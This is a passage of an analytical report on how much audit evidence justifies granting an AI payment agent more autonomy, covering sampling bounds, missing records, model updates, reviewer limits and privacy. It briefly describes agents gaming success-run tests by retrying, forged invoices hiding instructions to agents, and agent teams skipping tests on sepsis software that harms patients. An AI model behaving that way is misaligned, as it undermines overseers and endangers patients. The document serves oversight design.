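An agent's limit could rise and fall in the same way, below a fixed ceiling like the one in Shajari's design. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes letting the agent's authority shrink at any time but grow only on specified evidence. If the agent can produce that evidence itself, for example by running its own tests, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to raise its limit to the ceiling. Whoever sets the ceiling should therefore keep it low enough that the worst harm an agent could do under it is tolerable.

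### How many clean records are enough?

Suppose an auditor picks n of an agent's past payments at random and finds that every one followed the rules. If the agent really broke the rules at a rate p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample so large that this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

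For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 2,995 payments.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean records needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of error-free cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate. A doctor with a true error rate of 45% could still get all five treatments required in Texas right. Five correct treatments may be enough for a licensed doctor, but they would be weak evidence about an agent that can repeat a mistake thousands of times.

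Taneja and Weber (2026) sell software for controlling agents, and acknowledge that by default it requires only ten clean approvals before granting more autonomy. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, they calculate that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They propose requiring 29 to 149 in a row for most types of action. For 13 of their 33 types, including destructive commands and access to credentials, they propose that no clean record should justify more autonomy.

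If the test is a run of successes, an agent that can keep trying will eventually pass by luck. For a tolerable failure rate of 5%, Taneja and Weber require 59 successes in a row. An agent that failed 10% of the time would achieve this after about 5,000 attempts on average. An auditor should therefore choose the sample in advance and count every failure in it. A failure need not end the process, but it increases the number of trials required. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing software trained by trial and error, ruling out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

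Existing fraud rates give a rough idea of how low an agent's rate of rule violations might have to be. According to the European Central Bank (ECB), fraud in 2024 made up 0.033% of the value of card payments in Europe and 0.001% of the value of bank transfers. Showing that an agent broke the rules in fewer than 0.001% of its payments would take about 300,000 clean records. The comparison is loose, because most rule violations are not fraud and the ECB's figures measure the value of payments rather than their number.

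### When missing records set the limit

Suppose the auditor samples 3,000 payments and finds no violations, but 15 of them are undecidable because the surviving records cannot settle whether they followed the rules. If the auditor ignored those 15, the upper bound on the violation rate would stay at about 0.1%. But all 15 might be violations. The auditor then has to find the rate p at which 15 or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time:

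Σ C(3000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0 to 15

The answer is about 0.77%, nearly eight times the original bound, although nobody has observed a single mistake.

A larger sample barely helps if the same share of records is missing. With 150 undecidable payments out of 30,000, the bound is still about 0.57%, and no sample size could bring it below 0.5%. Finding the missing evidence helps much more. If the bank and the authorisation server could show that 12 of the original 15 payments were correct, the remaining three would give a bound of about 0.26%. The deployer should therefore fix its logging before paying for more audits.

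Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty about undecidable payments. An auditor deciding whether to raise the agent's limit should count them as violations, because otherwise the deployer could gain by logging less. The auditor should not make that assumption when deciding whether to blame someone for a payment. The auditor should also draw the sample from the bank's ledger, which includes payments that never reached the agent's log.

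### What could make a clean sample misleading?

A random sample supports a conclusion about past payments. Raising the limit also requires a prediction about future payments, which can be wrong for several reasons.

Errors may come in clusters. Suppose that in one week out of 100, a supplier's system sends garbled invoices and the agent gets every payment wrong. Its long-run error rate is 1%, but a 13-week quarter has an 88% chance of containing no bad week. An auditor could sample 3,000 payments from that quarter, find no errors and report an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate, a tenth of the true long-run rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a hidden common cause makes a series of events far more likely than its average rate suggests. Sampling over a longer period, with different suppliers and seasons,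 reduces the risk.

People may also have been approving the agent's actions during the period. Taneja and Weber point out that if a reviewer rejects the bad ones, a clean history partly reflects the reviewer's work, and raising the agent's limit would remove that reviewer. A deployer can log each proposed payment before the reviewer sees it and count rejected payments as the agent's errors, but this misses any errors the reviewer doesn't notice.

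Zhang and Zhang note that a record of competent work does not show that an agent can resist malicious instructions, so the deployer has to test that separately. If one invoice in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. A fraudster may also adapt by sending harmless invoices until the agent's limit rises.

Finally, the formula counts a wrong $20 payment the same as a wrong $2 million payment. If an agent makes 50,000 payments a year, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 means 50 wrong payments a year. With a $500 cap on each payment, those 50 could cost at most $25,000. Without a cap, one of them could cost more than the agent has ever saved. A clean history of small payments provides little evidence about large ones, so the deployer should raise the cap in steps and audit each new range separately. It should also cap the daily total, since a fault could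 affect hundreds of payments at once.

Limits set in money do not work for protecting a patient's safety. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions, based partly on reputation, for routine tasks that can be easily reversed. For areas such as health care, it suggests permissions that adapt to the risk. An enrolment agent might earn the right to send appointment reminders but not to enrol anyone.

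### What a model update should do to earned autonomy

A clean record is evidence only about the version of the agent that produced it. Zhang and Zhang propose that each permission list the changes to the agent that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be well within the permission's limits. The rules for a payment agent might look like this:

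| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What the deployer could do |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions, or new lessons in the agent's memory | The agent may treat the same invoice differently | Return to the starting limit and retest |
| New tool or bank account | The agent can do things nobody has audited | Start the new tool or account at the lowest limit |
| New sub-agent | Nobody has checked its work | Give it its own, smaller limit |
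| New task, such as adding suppliers | Mistakes may do more harm, even with identical software | Start a separate history |

Resetting the agent to its starting limit after every correction to its instructions would discourage useful fixes, so the deployer and auditor could agree in advance on small changes that need only a short test. Before switching to a new model, the deployer should rerun old cases in a test system and compare the two models' decisions. This can reveal many problems in a day, but it doesn't show how the new model will handle invoices unlike the old ones, so the agent should then work under a low limit until an auditor has sampled its new payments.

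Collecting enough records can take longer than the model stays in use. An agent that makes 200 payments a day produces 3,000 records in 15 days, but it needs 150 days to produce the 30,000 required to support a claim of fewer than 1 violation in 10,000. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, no model will be in use long enough to reach 30,000. The deployer could keep the old model longer, but it might miss security improvements. The deployer also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes, because a vendor that hosts the model could otherwise replace it without the deployer noticing.

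### Can people review this much work?

At four minutes per record, a person would need 200 hours to check 3,000 payments and 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to check 30,000. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every violation. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, the bound rises by a factor of 1/s. A reviewer who finds three in ten planted errors can therefore support an upper bound of only about 0.33% from 3,000 clean records, not 0.1%.

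Two studies give good reason to expect reviewers to miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a smaller study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident in their work but missed hidden defects because they ran only generic checks.

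Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that judged the interface by its reviewers' confidence would have wrongly concluded that it made them more accurate. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in clinical trials, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other.

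Reviewers may also get worse at their job over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent erodes the skills people need to oversee it, especially for rare events. An insurer could have its reviewers decide some claims without seeing the agent's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and provide an independent check on the agent.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to choose what to review. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the organisation picks the rule that releases the most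 answers without review while keeping the error rate among them below a set limit. The experts have to grade answers that the rule would release, because good results on other answers would not show that these were safe.

### Why a team of AI reviewers may check less

Companies will be tempted to have AI agents read the records, perhaps with several checking each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can become less careful in a team. In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the available data, so the agents had to choose which to give up.

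The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from its model's general ability or from tests of one agent.

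In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished system, to discover that it was harming patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Naming a lead without the specification helped less consistently.

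Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their agents were building software rather than auditing logs, but an audit could fail in a similar way. If one agent checks amounts, another checks approvals and a third checks account numbers, they may all miss that three unrelated suppliers have switched to the same new bank account. The deployer should make one reviewer responsible for the whole payment and able to stop it. An agent could do the review, but a named person should be accountable for it.

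### Regulators' own agents

Regulators have the same shortage of reviewers. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA, which already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that it was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. LawFuel reports that an FCA speech in October described the FCA as becoming an "agentic regulator".

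A regulator's agent could match every payment in a firm's log to the bank's ledger, which no team of inspectors could do by hand. But it could miss the same mistakes the firm's agent misses if both use the same model. Logs also contain text written by outsiders, so a forged invoice could include hidden instructions to both agents. Inspectors should therefore check some firms at random, including ones the agent ranks as low risk, and a person should decide whether to act against a firm. The regulator would also need records of its own agent's work, since a firm that loses its permission will want to know why.

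### Who may see the records, and for how long?

Payment logs can reveal a person's debts or religion, and enrolment and claims logs contain medical histories. Giving more people access to these logs makes abuse by agents easier to find but leaks more likely.

| Arrangement | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The regulator can check any rule on any action | Exposes every customer and creates a valuable target for hackers |
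| Random sample | The regulator can estimate the violation rate | Can miss rare problems |
| Selective disclosure | The regulator sees only the fields a rule needs | Cannot reveal problems in the hidden fields |
| Trusted auditor | An auditor sees the records and reports the results | The auditor may depend on the deployer for its fees |

For supplier payments, a sample with selective disclosure would often be enough, because an auditor can check compliance with most of the rules from a few fields. The deployer should lodge a checkpoint of its log with an outsider before the auditor draws the sample, because otherwise it could correct the chosen records before disclosing them. For denied claims and trial enrolments, the auditor may need the whole file to judge whether the agent ignored something important. A trusted auditor suits these cases better, and the regulator should choose the auditor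 or at least be able to repeat part of the work.

Regulators do not always need individual records. Under the EU's payment exemption, they can ask for a firm's fraud rates and how it calculates them. Texas insurers report each year on the exemptions they grant and withdraw, and the state removes identifying details before it releases the reports. Zhao recommends that even the independent record keep only the fields needed for the verdict, and that access and retention be limited.

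The GDPR generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, while other laws, such as those for US lenders and marketplace brokers, require companies to keep records for years. Even lawful deletion can weaken an agent's case for more autonomy. In the earlier example, if the bank deletes the details of 15 payments before an auditor can check them, those payments become undecidable and the bound rises to 0.77%. The bank should have each quarter's sample audited before deleting anything. The auditor could then keep the sampled records for longer, in case someone disputes the verdict, while the bank deletes the rest on schedule.

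Storage is cheap. Taneja and Weber's system adds about 12 KB per check, or roughly 220 GB a year for an agent that takes 50,000 actions a day, though the system slowed down as its store grew. Reviewers and auditors cost far more, and small firms have fewer actions to spread that cost over. Small firms also accumulate records more slowly, since an agent that makes 20 payments a day needs 150 days to produce 3,000 records and more than four years to produce 30,000.

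Small firms that use the same agent with the same settings could pool their records. A hundred firms making 20 payments a day each would produce 3,000 in a day and a half. But a good average could hide one firm whose unusual invoices lead the agent to make mistakes, and whoever combined the records would see all the firms' suppliers. Many small firms would do better to keep approving payments themselves. At four minutes each, 20 payments take 80 minutes a day, and letting the agent make the smallest ones without approval would reduce that time without requiring a large audit.
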